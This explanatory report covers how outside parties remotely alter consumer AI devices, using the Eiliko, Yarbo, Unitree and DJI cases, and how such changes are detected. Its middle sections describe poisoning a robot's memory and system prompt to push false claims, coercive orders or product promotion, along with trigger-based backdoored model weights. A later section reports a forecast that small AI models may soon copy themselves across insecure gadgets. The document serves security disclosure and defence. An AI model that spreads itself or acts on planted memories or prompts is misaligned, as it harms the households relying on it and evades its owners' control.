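# Remote changes to AI devices after sale: how outside parties make them, and how they can be detected, limited and accounted for

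## What does it mean to change an AI device from a distance?

A personal AI device is a consumer product that uses artificial intelligence to talk with its user, monitor its surroundings or run the home. Common kinds are companion robots, smart glasses and home assistants. Most stay connected to the internet and rely on computers that belong to the vendor (the company that sells the device or runs its service) or to the vendor's suppliers, so their behaviour can change after the sale without anyone touching them. A remote modification is a change to the behaviour of a device already in use, made over a network by an outside party (anyone other than the device's owner or user).

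In a case from October 2026, the French security researcher Sammy Azdoufal examined Eilik and Eiliko, companion robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, he could switch a robot to a different AI model, replace its voice and rewrite the instructions that govern its personality, and by his account the owner would have had no sign of it. "The brain isn't in the robot," he warned. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* recounts that Azdoufal remotely altered the memory of an Eiliko bought by Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, and redirected its model. The toy then called Hollister "Martha" and told him that his parents had died in a car crash. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could reach 68,000 robots, apparently the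 company's whole active fleet.

### One question, from microphone to motor

The easiest way to learn the vocabulary is to follow one sentence through one machine. The robot in this example is imaginary, but its design is based on the manual for M5Stack's *StackChan*, a real desktop robot, and on what StackChan users have published about theirs. It has two microphones, a speaker, a small camera, a screen for a face and two motors that turn and tilt its head. Its owner, Ana, switches it on and asks what she should take for a sore throat.

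A StackChan contacts a server every time it starts, which gives outside parties a chance to change it before Ana says anything. *OTA server verification*, written by a hobbyist who runs such a robot from home servers, describes the exchange based on the robot's code rather than recorded traffic. The robot sends an inventory of itself: chip, memory, software version, network address and a hash of its software. Data that a device sends back about itself is called telemetry. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. In practice, changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the server's operator can tell which software each robot runs. The server's reply contains the address of the machine that will handle Ana's voice, so whoever writes the reply decides where her words go. The reply may also contain the location of new software, and a flag that makes the robot install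 that software even if it is no newer than the old.

Firmware is the basic software stored on a device that starts it and runs its hardware. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as something that makers often install permanently and rarely or never update. Companion robots no longer fit that description. A StackChan looks for new firmware each time its owner opens the AI mode, then downloads it, installs it and restarts, and the manual describes no step at which the owner can decline. This is an over-the-air update, meaning new software or settings that reach a device through a network instead of a cable. Firmware controls the microphones and the small light that glows green while the robot is listening, so a new version could change what either of them does.

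The usual safeguard against a stranger supplying the new version is a digital signature. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a code for each firmware file. The robot checks the code with a matching public key and refuses any file that fails. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of security flaws in consumer robots, describes a HOBOT household robot whose update service accepted any firmware because it checked no signature. Even a valid signature proves only that the holder of the key approved the file, not that the file is good for Ana.

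Ana now says the wake phrase and then her question. Robots can turn speech into text on board, on distant servers, or partly on each. Amazon's Astro home robot relies on the cloud, according to *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, and so does Ana's robot. Her robot detects the wake phrase itself and streams the rest to the vendor's server, where one program detects that she has stopped talking and another transcribes her words. The server's operator can keep the recording and can also change the text, which is all that every later step works from.

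The server then passes the question to a language model, the kind of AI that produces text. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it acquired in training. In *Architecture*, the same hobbyist's account of the whole system, a fairly small model with about four billion weights handles ordinary chat. Even compressed to half a byte each, those weights fill around two gigabytes, more than a hundred times the 16 megabytes of storage in a StackChan, so the model has to run elsewhere. Along with the question, the model receives notes from earlier conversations and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions on what character to play and what to avoid. The model and the text and software that steer it make up the AI module, the part of a product that produces its intelligent behaviour, whether it runs on the device or on a server.

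An outside party can change an AI device in several ways. One is to retrain the model, which alters its weights, or to replace it with another model. A much easier way is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to recommend a particular brand of lozenge when the user mentions a sore throat. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture (the plan for combining those parameters), and a system as the model plus the components around it. By that definition, the lozenge line changes the system but not the model, so checking the weights would not detect it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists other changes that such a check would also miss, including changes to the filters that screen replies, the sources from which the model retrieves information, and the rules that decide which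 model receives a question.

The answer comes back as text, and another program turns it into a synthetic voice. The server sends the sound to the robot along with a cue for the face. In the hobbyist's set-up, the model begins each reply with an emoji, which the server removes and translates into an expression. Commands for the body travel over the same connection. Espressif's *Xiaozhi AI Chatbot*, the chipmaker's documentation for the voice service in robots like this one, covers control of motors and lights, as well as a reboot command that the robot's software can carry out or ignore.

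*Architecture* also lists what the person running the servers can order directly. That person can make the robot say any sentence as if it were its own, turn its head, take a photograph, overwrite the files that describe its personality, or swap the model while the service is running. Making the robot speak this way requires no AI, so Ana would hear about lozenges in the usual voice even though the model never received her question.

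Real products have this many entry points too. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, and found ten security flaws across its wireless set-up, phone app, cloud accounts and expansion ports. One flaw concerned the AI model, whose safety rules worked less well in some languages than in others, but they concluded that the main risks came from the systems around the model.

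### Who the outside party can be

The vendor is the obvious candidate for making remote changes, since the robot contacts the vendor's server by design and the vendor normally holds the signing key. The model's supplier is another candidate, because many makers of toys and gadgets rent a model instead of training one. The replies of Energize Lab's robots, for example, come from Qwen, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba.

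A supplier can withdraw its model, as OpenAI did in November 2025 when it suspended FoloToy, the Singapore maker of an AI teddy bear named Kumma. The consumer group PIRG had reported that the bear gave details on how to find and light matches, according to *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), from the US public broadcaster OPB. A supplier can also replace a model and keep its name. Abraham and Bucknall cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model. DeepSeek recorded one such upgrade in its public change log, but a family whose talking toy uses the model has no reason to read that log, or even to know that the toy depends on DeepSeek.

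The hobbyist's servers accept the command that rewrites the robot's personality only from the machine running the server. This helps keep strangers out, but it doesn't stop a rogue employee who can log in to that machine. Any computer that can reach the server can send the camera command, unless the operator blocks access.

A government can compel the vendor to make a change, or require it to build in access beforehand. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telecommunications carriers to build in a way for the authorities to intercept communications. The law covers interception, not alteration, but it is relevant here because in 2024 US officials found that Chinese hackers had been using the same facilities.

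The last outside party is the intruder, who needs a security flaw, a stolen password or access set up for someone else. At Energize Lab, the flaw was that some cloud systems never checked who was connecting. Cybernews reports that hackers had broken into one of the company's servers before Azdoufal investigated.

There are good reasons to allow remote changes. Software ships with faults that people discover only later, and a device that nobody can reach remotely keeps them unless the owner plugs in a cable or the maker recalls it. Energize Lab cannot close the holes in its cloud without changing a service that all its talking robots depend on. AI also introduces faults in what a device says. After the Kumma affair, FoloToy said that it had installed new safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. Remote updates can also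 add features. The StackChan manual marks several, including voice calls, as not yet available, and buyers will get those through an update if they get them at all. Whether an owner may refuse a security patch is a separate and harder question.

### Open or concealed, authorised or not

A remote-access channel is a connection through which an outside party can read from a device or send it commands. A channel is open if the vendor discloses it, for example in a manual or privacy policy, and concealed if only the people who built or found it know about it. A backdoor is a concealed way into a system that bypasses its normal permissions. NIST's security glossary defines the term more broadly, as "an undocumented way of gaining access to computer system", which would include a service login that an engineer forgot to write down.

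A change is authorised if the person who makes it has the vendor's permission and stays within it, whether or not the owner has agreed. Both authorised and unauthorised changes can go through open or hidden channels.

| | Open channel | Concealed channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised change** | The vendor sends a bug fix through the update process that its manual describes. | Engineers, with their manager's approval, adjust robots through a maintenance login that no document mentions. |
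| **Unauthorised change** | Someone on the home Wi-Fi forges the reply to the robot's documented start-up message and sends it to a different voice server. | A dismissed engineer uses a login hidden in the firmware to rewrite the robot's personality. |

The forged reply is a real possibility. *OTA server verification* warns that the start-up exchange in the hobbyist's set-up has neither authentication nor encryption, so someone on the same network who controls the reply could direct the robot to a hostile server or hostile firmware. All the details of that route are public. The maintenance login is harder to judge, because the engineers are following their employer's rules and may be helping Ana, but she cannot object to a connection she doesn't know about.

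### Three questions to ask of any change

Who could make it? Who knew of it? Who agreed to it?

Before buying a robot, a customer can ask who would be able to change it remotely. For Ana's robot, that includes the vendor, the model's supplier, any employee with the right login, any government that can compel one of them, and anyone who finds a security flaw.

Ana may know that updates exist but not know that one arrived last night. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves towards its users and is not publicly disclosed. Their example is an undisclosed change to a safety filter, which counts even if the weights stay the same.

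Agreement to a remote change has to come from the people who live with the device. A vendor's permission to its own staff does not count. The person affected is not always the owner, as when a parent buys a toy bear that a child talks to.

Only OpenAI could have cut off FoloToy, and it announced the step, so anyone who followed the news could know. Families with a bear at home had no say, though few would have objected. In Azdoufal's experiment on the reporter Hollister's Eiliko, anyone who found the same flaws could have made the change. Hollister had bought the robot to report on it and evidently agreed to the experiment. If Azdoufal had done the same thing to another of the 68,000 robots, the technical steps would have been identical and the toy could have spoken the same words about a car crash, but the person hearing them would not have known about the change or agreed to it.

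## How can an outside party alter what the device says and does?

Azdoufal changed Hollister's Eiliko by editing text and settings on Energize Lab's servers, without sending the toy any new software. The toy kept playing whatever speech those servers returned. Other changes must reach the device itself, as a file it stores or a command it carries out. Where a change is located largely determines whether the owner can notice it and whether she can remove it.

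Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes a company can make to an AI system after release into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights, such as the system prompt, the filters, the tools the model can use, the rules for choosing a model for each question and the computing power allowed for each answer. Surface-layer changes affect how people interact with the model. For example, a company's own chatbot may behave differently from the version it sells to developers, or a service may swap one model for another mid-conversation.

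Abraham and Bucknall designed this scheme for AI services that run on a company's servers, so it fits the part of Ana's robot that runs there. It has no category for firmware or for an order to turn a motor. It can also put changes that look the same to an owner in different layers. A vendor that retrains its model makes a model-layer change. A vendor that points the robot at a different model edits a routing rule, which belongs to the system layer, unless the switch happens mid-conversation, which puts it at the surface. In each case, Ana notices that her robot answers differently. The layers matter more for oversight. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current AI rules apply mainly to the weights, while many of the changes happen elsewhere.

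### Changes on the server

An outside party can replace the model by editing one setting on the server, without sending anything to the robot. A different model then answers from the next question on. It gets the same system prompt and the same notes on the family, so the character keeps its name and memories. The swap changes whatever came from training, including what the model knows, how it phrases things and what it refuses to discuss. An owner who talks to the robot every day may notice a change in tone, but she could easily attribute it to chance, because a language model's wording varies anyway. If the replacement runs on an intruder's own computer, the intruder also receives the text of every question.

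Suppliers routinely make such swaps, usually for ordinary reasons. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew its model Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until 10 September. Two talking toys built on that model could have lost it almost five months apart, depending on which company their makers rented it from. Groq, which runs other developers' models for paying customers, states in its documentation that it automatically redirects requests for some older models to newer ones. The numerical precision at which a company runs a model can also affect the model's answers, but of the seven hosting companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model.

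An outside party can change how the robot behaves by rewriting a few sentences of its system prompt. The server attaches the prompt to each request, so a new version can take effect the next time Ana speaks. A family will notice if a cheerful robot turns sullen overnight, but they can easily miss an instruction that applies only when a certain subject comes up, as the lozenge line does. In May 2025, people discovered an unauthorised edit to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok because it made the chatbot bring up one political topic in unrelated conversations.

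An outside party can also alter the device's memory, which is harder to detect. A language model retains nothing between conversations by itself and relies on the server's notes. Suppose someone inserts a note that Ana's doctor recommends a certain brand of lozenge. The model receives and uses it just like the genuine notes. No instruction tells the model to advertise anything, and a check of the weights and the system prompt would find both unchanged. Whoever writes a system prompt presumably reads it over at some point, but notes accumulate automatically and perhaps nobody ever reads them. Whether Ana notices the false note depends on what she can check for herself, as Hollister could when he knew at once that his name was not Martha.

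A filter is a program, often a small model itself, that checks the question before the main model receives it or the reply before the robot speaks it. An operator can loosen a filter, or tighten it so that the robot starts avoiding certain subjects. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies content filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own service lacks them, so two toys running the same model can give the same child different answers. Owners will find a tightened filter annoying and may complain, but they won't notice a loosened one until the robot answers a question it would previously have avoided.

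An operator might use routing rules to send short questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or to cut the computing power for each answer in the evening, when many people are talking to their robots. A rule can also depend on the account, so one household gets a different model from everybody else. That household would have trouble finding out, because its neighbours' robots and online reviews would only show how the normal product behaves.

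A robot's assurances about itself are not evidence. When Hollister asked his Eiliko whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but TechSpot reports that Azdoufal had a complete transcript within minutes. A language model generates such an answer from its training and its prompt, without access to the server's settings or access logs unless someone connects it to them.

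### Changes sent into the device

Ana's chat model is far too big to run on her robot, but the program that listens for the wake phrase does run there. Such programs are usually small neural networks, and the vendor can send new weights for them as a file. The robot might then respond to a second phrase, or more readily to the old one, and stream more of the household's talk to the server. Ana would see the green light come on at odd moments, but that also happens when a wake-phrase detector makes an ordinary mistake.

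Larger machines keep more models on board. In Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, a researcher warns that someone who breaks into Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot weighing about 90 pounds, could swap its image-recognition models and disable its collision detection. Altered weights are also harder to inspect than altered text, because a model is a long list of numbers, while anyone who opens a doctored system prompt can read the instructions in it. Whoever alters a model can also train it to behave normally until a particular word or image appears, so an owner would have to come across that trigger by chance to notice the change.

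Replacing the firmware gives the outside party the most control over the machine itself. Besides the microphones and the listening light, new firmware can change how the motors work, which server the robot contacts, and whether the robot will accept the next update. Ana might notice a restart. She could check the version number in the settings menu, but the firmware supplies that number, so a hostile replacement can display the old one. The inventory her robot sends at start-up has the same weakness, because the robot's own software reports the hash.

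Digital signatures are supposed to prevent this, provided that outsiders cannot get at the keys. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes protection on Unitree's firmware that relied on key material available to attackers, so that the company's robots might trust an update that a stranger had altered. (CVE numbers identify publicly reported security flaws.)

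The simplest way is to send the device a direct command, such as "turn left" or "take a photograph". The device carries it out, and nothing stored on it has to change. An owner will notice a robot vacuum that starts moving in the middle of the night, but may well not notice it taking a photograph. Vendors can't simply remove this channel, because phone apps that start a vacuum remotely typically send commands through the vendor's server. For each command, the server has to check that the sender is a customer and that the device belongs to that customer.

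Before his work on the Eiliko, Azdoufal found that DJI, the Chinese company best known for drones, had neglected the ownership check for its robot vacuum, the Romo. In February 2026 he showed that DJI's servers accepted one owner's credential (the secret that proves to a server who is connecting) for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The credential was genuine, so the login itself would not have looked suspicious. Fortune (2026) linked the affair to other recent stories about cameras in the home and to a warning from the security company Thales about adding autonomous AI agents to such devices.

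DJI then sent out its fixes automatically, without owners having to do anything. An owner who missed the news might never have noticed that strangers could access the vacuum one week, or that it had been repaired by the next. If the repair had required 7,000 people to press a button, many of the vacuums would have stayed exposed for months.

Other products have the same fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the fault in the cloud service of Yarbo, a maker of garden robots, where a single stolen credential could give access to the whole fleet. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports flaws that let strangers control other people's Shark vacuums.

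### What a factory reset undoes

People often reset a device when they suspect something is wrong with it, but a factory reset usually erases the settings and the user's data and leaves the installed software in place. It also doesn't change anything on the vendor's servers. Ana's robot would restart, connect to the same address as before and get the same altered prompt.

| Change | Where it sits | Effect of a factory reset |
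|---|---|---|
| Different model on the server | Vendor's or supplier's server | None |
| Rewritten system prompt | Usually the vendor's server | None |
| Edited memory | Usually the vendor's server | Removes the edit only if the vendor also deletes its records for that robot or account |
| Changed filter or routing rule | Vendor's or supplier's server | None, unless the rule applies to an account that the owner then abandons |
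| New weights on the device | Device | Removes them only if the reset restores the original file |
| Replaced firmware | Device | Usually none, since the reset is itself a function of the installed software |
| Direct command | Nowhere, once the device has obeyed | None, and the sender can send another |

Some devices keep a copy of their original firmware and can restore it. Restoring it removes a hostile replacement but also brings back every flaw the vendor has fixed since the device left the factory, at least until the next update. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a disclosure by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), reports that a backdoor in Yarbo's robots survives both factory resets and ordinary firmware updates. If the change is on the server, the owner's only dependable remedy is to disconnect the robot, which also ends conversation on a product like Ana's.

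### The Eilik and Eiliko robots

Azdoufal and his wife bought their Eiliko robot in a Japanese shop in the summer of 2026. He installed the robot's app and took the software apart to see how it communicated with the company. Cybernews reports that every server address in the app used plain HTTP, so the traffic lacked the encryption that normally stops others on the network from reading or altering it. Some parts of the cloud required passwords, but Clubic found that many of the administrators' passwords were on the lists of common passwords that attackers try first.

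He tested the changes to model, voice and personality on robots speaking English and French. After one edit to its memory, the robot insisted that the Earth was flat and warned its listener not to fall off. When Hollister objected that a teacher had told him otherwise, it answered, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat," and said it had checked. After another memory edit, the robot expressed prejudice against people with green hair. In a later test, Hollister's robot gave sexually explicit and coercive orders.

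Some safeguards still worked after the robot was altered. TechSpot reports that it advised against getting into a stranger's car and dodged a question about vaccines and autism. These responses may come from the underlying model's training, which editing the robot's memory does not change. If so, they offer limited protection, because an intruder who can replace the model can choose one without that training.

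Azdoufal's claim that owners would have no indication of the switch is plausible for the model, but less so for the voice, which anyone can hear, even if many owners would take a new one for an update. Hollister knew that a researcher was interfering with his toy, so his experience is little evidence of how long an unsuspecting family would take to notice, especially since a six-year-old who hears that the Earth is flat might not find it odd.

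Nine of the flaws appeared in the public CVE catalogue on 15 October 2026, four of them rated critical. One of the nine, CVE-2026-105038, let anyone change the robot's AI model without logging in, and scored 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Clubic reports that the highest score was 9.9. It also lists updates that the robots downloaded without verification and an administrator password left at its default.

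Internal company data that Azdoufal obtained puts total production at around 171,000 robots, most of them Eilikos. Owners had registered roughly 74,500, and between 61,500 and 68,000 had connected to the cloud within the past year. These active robots, about four in ten of those ever made, are the ones at risk. Azdoufal said an attacker could make changes like his to all of them at once.

Accounts differ on how many conversations he could read. Cybernews, drawing on his report, gives about 8.3 million, stored as readable text in a database in Beijing. TechSpot, relaying The Verge's investigation, gives 13 million. The two figures may cover different things or come from different times, but even the lower one is more than 120 conversations per active robot.

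Outside parties can alter a device's behaviour more effectively if they can also read the data held about its users. The service analysed conversations every night and built household profiles with 24 categories of information. Almost 32,000 of the profiles related to children. One adult's profile recorded that she had trouble trusting her family and felt isolated. Someone who can read that entry and write to the robot's memory can tailor a lie to her and have the robot she confides in tell it to her.

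The robots' firmware was also at risk. Energize Lab shared a server with two Pakistani organisations, one of them a college in Rawalpindi, and in March 2026 attackers installed malicious software on that server through the college's website. Azdoufal judged that they were "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", but he found no evidence that they had replaced it. If they had, repairing the cloud alone would not have removed the hostile version from robots that had already installed it.

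For weeks the company barely reacted. The Verge wrote to ten of its email addresses and tried to reach employees on LinkedIn, and received a vague promise to inform the technical team and an automatic message. Long after Azdoufal's 72-hour deadline had passed, 42 of the 44 problems he could check from outside remained open, according to Clubic. Owners could do little in the meantime, since changing their account passwords would not have fixed any of the security holes in the cloud. Azdoufal advised them not to share sensitive information and to consider switching off the online chats.

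Energize Lab has since acknowledged the basic security problems and apologised, according to *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*, a Turkish news report from TGRT Haber. The company said publicly that it had closed outside access, disabled the interface that let people change the robots' replies remotely, and suspended long-term memory. People had paid for the memory feature, which will presumably stay off until the company can protect it. The reported measures do not include checking the memories already stored, so an entry that a stranger planted in September could return when the feature does.

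### Models that copy themselves

An AI model, rather than a person, could carry out the attack. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning in October 2026 that small AI models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap, poorly secured gadgets. Anthropic was forecasting what models will be able to do, not describing an outbreak. The model would have to fit on the device. A desktop robot like Ana's has no room for a chat model, but a television box or home router may have room for a small one. The model would also need a way in, which missing logins, default passwords and unverified updates already provide. Unlike the changes to the Eiliko, it could use a gadget's processor and connection without changing its ordinary behaviour, so a family might notice only a slow television, or nothing at all.

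## How are hidden remote channels built into products, and how are they found?

A home router blocks most attempts by strangers to reach a robot from the internet. The devices in a house usually share one public address, so when a connection arrives that no device requested, the router has no record of where to send it and drops it. But when Ana's robot contacts its server, the router records the connection and lets the server's replies back in, as it must for anyone in the house to load a web page.

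Whoever builds a remote-access channel has the device start the connection. A program on a robot, for example, connects to a server at start-up and keeps the connection open by sending small messages from time to time. A support engineer logs in to the same server from her office. The server sends her commands through the open connection, and the router lets them in as if they were replies. A second program on the robot carries them out. Engineers call this a reverse tunnel because the commands travel in the opposite direction from the original connection request.

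The technique has legitimate uses. A phone app that starts a vacuum from the office works in much the same way, and free programs such as FRP (short for "fast reverse proxy") can set up a tunnel in minutes. A tunnel that the vendor doesn't disclose is easy to overlook because its traffic on the home network looks like that of any other device connecting to its manufacturer.

### Yarbo's yard robots

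Yarbo's garden robots mow grass, clear snow or blow leaves, depending on the attachment. The base machine costs more than €5,000 in Europe, weighs over 200 pounds and has four cameras. Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, began analysing Yarbo's Android app in March 2026 and moved on to a copy of the robot's files in April.

Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026) describes a tunnel found in the robot, which kept a constant connection to the company's servers. Many gadgets do this to get updates, but this connection also let the person at the other end log in as "root". The robot runs Linux, where the root account can read, change or delete anything. Someone using that account could replace the software that steers the robot, including any AI that runs on board.

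The robot's software put the tunnel back whenever someone removed it. AHA! found that the login service was part of the firmware and that normal start-up restored it, so a factory reset did not get rid of it. Owners had no setting to turn it off. According to Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026), a scheduled task restarted the tunnel every minute. Another program restored certain files if they were deleted.

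Every Yarbo robot had the same nine-character root password, stored in readable form in the firmware. If a skilled owner changed it, the next update restored the original. Besides the password, an attacker needed only a robot's serial number. Serial numbers follow a predictable pattern, and INCIBE notes that the data the robots sent to Yarbo's cloud also exposed them.

Makris demonstrated all this to the reporter Sean Hollister. According to Hollister's *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (2026), Makris was tracking more than 11,000 robots worldwide, about 5,400 of them in the United States and Europe. (Kaspersky gives a total of 6,000, which may count only some regions or only the robots online at the time.) Makris took over one in upstate New York while it was mowing a field beside a house, and steered it with an on-screen joystick. He also retrieved owners' email addresses,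 Wi-Fi passwords and coordinates, and two owners in California confirmed that theirs were correct. Hollister then lay down in one owner's garden while Makris, in Germany, reversed the machine onto his chest with the blades off. Makris says that pressing the red emergency stop would not protect anyone for long, because a hacker can send a command that releases it.

The owner of that garden, a retired network architect named Matt Petach, had followed the standard advice and put the robot on an isolated guest network. That protected his computers, but Makris could still drive the robot because the guest network let it reach the internet. Blocking the login service's port at the router, one of AHA!'s temporary measures, stops direct connections from outside but not connections the robot opens itself. AHA!'s other suggestion, watching for unexpected outgoing connections, could reveal those, but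 SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* points out that the mower also has 4G, and that traffic never passes through a home router.

In June 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had no reports of public attacks on the flaws in Yarbo's app and cloud. This is only mildly reassuring, because an owner would have been unlikely to notice a careful intruder.

### Why the severity scores differ

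AHA! estimated the hidden service's severity at 7.2 out of 10 when it published the flaw in May. The US National Vulnerability Database raised the score to 9.8 on 26 October, according to the change log in vuln.today's *Yarbo firmware CVE-2026-7413* (2026), so both ratings can be found. The shared password is listed separately in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), also with a score of 9.8.

Only one input changed, the privileges an attacker needs beforehand, which went from "high" to "none". The formula adds a number for damage to a number for ease of attack. The damage number is about 5.9 in both cases because the service gives complete control of the robot. The ease number is about 1.2 if the attacker needs high privileges and about 3.9 if the attacker needs none. The totals, 7.11 and 9.76, round up to the two published scores.

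The higher score describes the danger better, because anyone could read the root password in the firmware of any Yarbo robot. The lower score is based on the assumption that few people know it.

### What Yarbo admitted, promised and delivered

Before Makris published, Yarbo's staff had played down the remote access. In a forum thread called *What information does yarbo have access to?*, an anonymous owner recalled technical support saying they could neither drive the robot nor watch its cameras live. The company told Makris that the remote access was a deliberate feature for solving customers' problems, and that his robot "remains completely secure and under your exclusive control." Researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Makris released everything on 7 May without giving Yarbo that time, on the grounds that it had built this flaw intentionally.

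The next day a co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, conceded in a public letter from Yarbo (2026) that the core technical findings were accurate, and apologised. He attributed the problem to old design choices, including "legacy support and maintenance capabilities" that gave users too little visibility or control. He said the program that restored deleted files was meant to guard against accidental deletion, but accepted that it could damage trust when it protected a remote-access tool. He said that in future only staff on an approved list could connect, and only after the user had agreed. The company would record who connected, when, why and under which work order. He expected the first phase of these changes within a week.

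On 11 May Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) praised the company's candour but objected that it was keeping the tunnel and offering no way to remove it. Kohlmann went further that same day, pledging in an interview with Hollister, reported in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (2026), that robots would have no remote backdoor unless the user opted in. A setup script might remain on the machine, but it would do nothing until the user triggered it to install a temporary, one-time tunnel.

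Yarbo has since published two progress reports. In the first, Yarbo (2026) said it had retired the old root password and revoked the tunnel's credentials. In the second, it announced separate credentials for each device and said the key improvements were in place.

| Yarbo's promise, May 2026 | What its two progress reports announced |
|---|---|
| Close off the old tunnel | Shared credentials revoked, server end disabled |
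| Retire the shared root password | Old password invalidated and replaced |
| Stop one stolen credential from opening the whole fleet | Connection credentials tied to each device's own certificate, from firmware 3.13.11 |
| Allow staff to connect only with the user's authorisation, and log each visit | No announcement |
| Make remote access something the user chooses to install | No announcement |

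Yarbo says it has closed the old remote access, but it has not yet announced the replacement that would give owners a say. It also did not report deleting the tunnel program or the login service from the robots. If they are still there, the company could presumably reopen the tunnel remotely. Kaspersky wrote on 2 July that it was still unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything.

Checking has also become harder. Kohlmann told Hollister that each robot would get its own root password, which Yarbo would not give to the owner. That is sound security, but Makris found the tunnel by reading files that such a password helps protect. Kohlmann was in touch with Makris in May, and Hollister thought Makris might be able to validate the changes.

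### Unitree's robot dog and humanoid

Makris had found something similar a year earlier. He and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, were tinkering with their own Unitree Go1 robot dogs when they came across a tunnel service that Unitree had pre-installed. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, identifies the service as CloudSail and describes robots that were continuously connected to the manufacturer's servers, possibly without the operator's knowledge.

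The service had a public web interface. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found it could see where the dogs were and watch the cameras of any that were online, without logging in. If the owner had left the default password on the dog's small internal computer, the visitor could take full control of the dog. The pair tested this on each other's dogs. They also found that dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. The flaw is now listed as critical in the public catalogue, as CVE-2025-2894.

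Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of the third-party tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It shut the service down, said that its newer dog and its humanoids were unaffected, and added that such tunnels are common in robots. Such tunnels may be common, but Unitree's reply did not address the researchers' other complaint, that nobody had told owners about the service.

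In September 2025, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) described a persistent connection in Unitree's G1 humanoid that sent sound, images, location and the state of the motors to outside servers without asking or notifying the user. The robot sent data every 300 seconds, and one service on board handled both software updates and incoming commands. Unitree advertises continuous over-the-air updates for the G1, so an owner knows that the robot communicates with the company. The combined service matters more than the interval, because the owner has no way to accept the updates while refusing the rest.

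Víctor Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, and his report recommends the kind of AI security tool that Alias develops. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about phrases such as "Trojan horse". It matters less for the recorded traffic, because anyone with a G1 could try to record it again, although he withheld the server addresses, which makes the comparison harder.

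### Buses and solar inverters

A product with its own mobile connection can be reached remotely without going through a router. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, took two electric buses underground, where outside signals could not reach them. One was made by the Chinese company Yutong and the other by the Dutch company VDL. Ruter concluded that Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile network to update software and run diagnostics. The VDL bus had no equivalent remote updating. Ruter also concluded that Yutong's access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. Ruter did not accuse Yutong of having used this capability, and Yutong answered that it follows the law wherever its vehicles run and uses their data for maintenance.

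Remote diagnosis is an ordinary feature of modern vehicles, so "backdoor" is an odd term for the Yutong link. Ruter knew that its buses were connected, and it learned from the test how much access the connection gave.

The solar inverter case is more alarming but much less well documented. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that US specialists who dismantle such equipment had found communication devices not listed in the product documents, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and some batteries. If the radios worked, someone could use them to bypass the firewalls that power companies install. But Reuters did not name the manufacturers and could not establish how many units the specialists had examined, and the findings came without photographs or part numbers that others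 could check. A radio may also be present because the manufacturer uses the same circuit board in a model that needs one. The report is a good reason to open more inverters, but it does not show that anyone planned to switch them off.

### Four ways to look

The least invasive method is to record the device's traffic. The researcher connects the device through a computer she controls and logs each server it contacts, when, and how much data passes. A regular signal, such as one every 300 seconds, shows up quickly. If the device encrypts its connections properly, she can see where the data goes and how much there is, but not what it contains. A tunnel that no engineer is using sends little more than keep-alive messages, and a channel that opens only on a particular date or for a particular customer may not open during the test. The log also does not include mobile data or Bluetooth. Modern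 Robotics & A.I. reports that in August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take full control of a G1 from Bluetooth range without pairing or a password. This was an ordinary flaw, not a vendor's hidden channel, but it would not have shown up in an internet log.

Researchers can learn more by reading the firmware, which they get from the vendor's update server, the phone app or the device's memory chip. They look for programs that run at start-up, user accounts, scheduled tasks, and passwords or server addresses written into the code. Makris found Yarbo's tunnel this way without waiting for anyone to use it. The G1 was harder to examine because Unitree had protected its configuration files with two layers of encryption. Mayoral-Vilches got through because every robot used the same keys. If Unitree had encrypted the files well, he might have had to rely on network traffic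 alone.

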